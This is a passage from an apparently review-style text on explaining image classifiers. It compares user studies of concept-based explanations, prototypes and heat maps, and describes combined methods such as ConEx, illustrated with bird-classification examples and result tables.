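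Each participant classified ten items under one of four conditions: with no support, with the model's predicted label, with the label and the detected concepts, or with the label and concepts they could switch on and off. In the last condition, the model updated its prediction after every change. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten. The table shows the participants' accuracy:

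| Support | Emails (%) | Birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly, with no significant differences among them. On birds, only the two conditions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but they weren't significantly better than the label alone. Most of the improvement over unaided decisions therefore appeared with the label alone.

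Concepts may be more useful when the model is wrong. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label. The bird task showed no such significant difference.

### Who corrected the model?

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). The others mostly edited concepts for good reason. With birds, participants changed 33 percent of the concepts that disagreed with the recorded labels and 5 percent of those that agreed. With emails, where the concepts were less clear, the figures were 22 and 9 percent.

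These corrections were associated with better decisions only in the bird task. Participants were right on 88 percent of the birds for which they had changed a concept and 79 percent of the others. Excluding participants who never edited a concept raised accuracy with editable concepts from 83 to 86 percent, significantly higher than the 79 percent with the label alone. On emails, participants did no better when they had changed a concept.

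The 86 percent may partly reflect who chose to edit. People who try the controls may also be more careful with the pictures, while the label-only group still included less careful participants. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole difference, because excluding the same kind of participant did not improve accuracy on emails. That is only indirect evidence, since extra care may help more with sparrows than with emails. A stronger test would require a randomly chosen half of the participants to check every concept.

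The bird study also lost participants unevenly. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without support and 9 were in the group with editable concepts. If the people who remained in the unsupported group were unusually attentive, the study may underestimate how much the model helped. The results were unchanged when the analysis included only the first 400 people, whom the researchers had assigned completely at random, but this does not remove the problem.

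### Does a familiar name create trust?

In this study, overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the label-only condition and either condition with concepts, although a reader may accept an easily understood term such as "striped chest" too readily. People who had edited concepts were slightly less likely than the label-only group to agree that the system could do better than a novice. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median rating was 3.5 compared with 4 on emails, and 4 compared with 5 on birds.

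Visible mistakes may explain part of this. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who could see the concepts but not edit them became less likely to follow a correct prediction as the number of wrong concepts increased. Wrong concepts had almost no such effect on people who could edit them. Familiar concept names are therefore probably most dangerous when users can't check them, for example when a concept refers to a blood value or the tone of a long document.

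The study had no heat-map condition, so it does not show whether highlighting the sparrow's chest would have helped as much as naming its stripes.

### Heat maps against other explanations

Few experiments have given people heat maps and concept-based explanations for the same task. One of the closest is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which compared heat maps with prototypes, image patches that show concepts without naming them. It includes 19 studies with 50 participants each, mostly on the CUB bird dataset.

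In one task, participants saw a bird and four possible predictions, each with an explanation but no species name, and had to pick the correct prediction. In another, they saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Besides Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, the researchers tested BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions and displays it as a heat map, and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

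| Method | Form | Correct prediction picked from four (%) | Wrong predictions accepted as right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Heat map | 71.2 | 67.2 |
| BagNet | Heat map | 45.6 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet | Prototypes | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | Prototypes | 33.8 | 62.8 |

The third column covers birds that the model had classified correctly. Participants chose among four species, so guessing would give 25 percent. They scored 16.7 points higher with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet, about half a standard deviation of their scores. But they did better with ProtoPNet than with BagNet, another heat map method, so the results do not show that heat maps are better in general. Grad-CAM stopped helping when the model was wrong, and participants then found the correct species only 26.4 percent of the time.

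Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, and most often with Grad-CAM. The study had no group without explanations, so it's unclear how much of this trust came from the explanations. Still, from these results, it seems that a heat map can be at least as persuasive as a prototype.

The comparison may have been unfair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach a prediction. It also criticises asking participants for detailed ratings, because people use such scales very differently. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. The results therefore apply to prototypes simplified for untrained people, and an expert who saw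 the whole calculation might do better.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), another large experiment, tested only heat maps. Its 1,150 participants studied examples of a model's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted the model's answers for new images. One model distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background. Heat maps helped people discover this, and Grad-CAM scored 1.34 for usefulness, where 1 means no better than having no explanation. Heat maps did not help with the errors of a classifier of everyday photographs. These results fit the watermark example. A heat map is most useful when the location alone reveals the problem, and less useful when the viewer also has to know what the model detected there.

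The same paper mentions an earlier study in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations did better than no explanation. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give another answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred concept-based explanations to heat maps and example pictures. But preference is a poor measure of how well explanations work, as their own experiment showed only a small benefit from concepts. The Trepan Reloaded study found that people worked better with ontology-based trees, but it compared them with other trees, not with feature attribution.

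These experiments therefore do not settle the main comparison. A direct test would give one group named concepts and another group heat maps, using the same model, pictures and decisions for both. It would also have to include models with hidden faults, some involving concepts on the list and some not, because the two kinds of explanation are likely to reveal different faults.

### Drawing a heat map for a concept

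One can also combine the two approaches by computing an attribution for a concept's value instead of the species score, as Margeloiu and colleagues did with their bird models. This works with most attribution methods, because the concept value is an output like any other.

For a convolutional network, Aysel and colleagues use a simple version that multiplies each feature map by the matching number in the concept vector and averages the results. Suppose there are two feature maps and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). A chest patch with feature values (1, 3) gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0, before dividing by the number of maps. A throat patch with (2, 0) gets 1.2, and a fence patch with (0, 1) gets 0.8. The map is brightest on the chest, as it should be for stripes.

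Such a map can reveal that a concept is misnamed. If a bottleneck's "striped chest" value actually detects the watermark in the corner of the picture, the map for this concept highlights that corner. The concept's name and value alone would not show this. An ordinary heat map for the species might also highlight the corner, but it would not show which concept was affected.

But the map doesn't show whether the prediction depends on the stripes. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, add this information as follows:

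1. Ask a language model which visible features distinguish each class.
2. Let a segmentation model outline these features in pictures of the class. Keep only features that occur often enough and cover enough of the object.
3. Subtract the average representation of other concepts' regions from that of the concept's own regions. The difference is the concept vector.
4. For a new picture, use this vector to compute a map of where the concept is present, with values from 0 to 1.
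5. Multiply this map by an attribution map that shows how much the concept's feature maps contributed to the predicted class at each position.
6. Cover the region where the concept appears and measure the relative drop in the class's probability. Use this drop as the concept's weight when adding the maps of all concepts together.

Continuing the example, suppose a stripes score of 3.0 counts as full presence:

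| Patch | Presence of stripes | Contribution to the class | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Throat | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Fence | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The network detects stripes mainly on the chest, but the product is highest on the throat, where a weak trace of the concept coincides with a large contribution. Someone who saw only the product might conclude that the model mistakes the throat for stripes, so showing the presence map and the attribution map as well is safer.

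### Does the combination work better?

Elisha and colleagues tested their method by revealing or hiding the highest-scoring pixels first. In the insertion test, the model's confidence should rise quickly as the pixels appear, so a high score is good. In the deletion test, it should fall quickly as they disappear, so a low score is good. The next table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where IIA is a newer attribution method from the same research group:

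| Attribution method | Insertion, alone | Insertion, with concepts | Deletion, alone | Deletion, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.9 | 58.7 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| SHAP | 47.5 | 57.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| IIA | 58.4 | 59.0 | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Adding concepts improved all three methods, the weakest one most. The best combination used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, and reached 59.2 and 8.3. Part of the gain may come from step 6 rather than the concepts, because that step covers regions and measures the drop in probability, much as the deletion test does.

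The FunnyBirds benchmark is a useful check because its artificial birds have parts that researchers can remove cleanly. ConEx scored 0.64 and the best heat-map method scored 0.61 on the benchmark's measure of whether an explanation picks out only the important parts. The concept list consisted of the benchmark's five parts, such as beak and wings, so the test could not show what happens when an important concept is missing.

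In one study, 58 participants each saw a picture with one highlighted concept and chose the matching explanation from five. They were right 72 percent of the time with ConEx, 58 percent with ACE and 34 percent with a third concept-based method, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The study didn't include ordinary heat maps, so it doesn't show whether combining concepts with attribution helps people.

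Combined methods can also work without naming the concepts. *FaCT* (2025) displays a discovered concept through the ten images that activate it most, each with a map of the pixels responsible. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) tests whether such examples are enough to produce a prediction. For each class, it takes six crops illustrating the class's concepts from images the model had assigned to other classes, and joins them into one picture. A ResNet-50 predicted the intended class for 71 percent of the classes. The concepts were therefore often enough to produce the prediction, but this does not prove that the model relies on them in ordinary images.

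Scores and heat maps do not easily show alternative grounds for an answer. Suppose a model answers "Savannah sparrow" if it detects a striped chest, or if it detects both a crested head and a white throat. For a bird with all three properties, the stripes alone are enough, and so are the crest and throat together. To change the answer, one has to remove the stripes and at least one of the other two. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026) adapts a method for finding such minimal sets of input features to find minimal sets of concepts. The adapted method erases concepts from the model's representation to test their effect, so, like other removal tests, it may also damage related information. It can also combine the results for many images, such as all those on which a model makes the same mistake.

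The gap in the concept list remains. ConEx would probably miss the watermark, because a language model asked to describe sparrows is unlikely to mention one, and step 2 favours features that cover the bird. If the classifier relies on the watermark, an explanation without it hides the fault, even though Elisha and colleagues suggest that tying explanations to meaningful concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. An analyst should therefore also look at an ordinary heat map and investigate any bright region that no concept accounts for.
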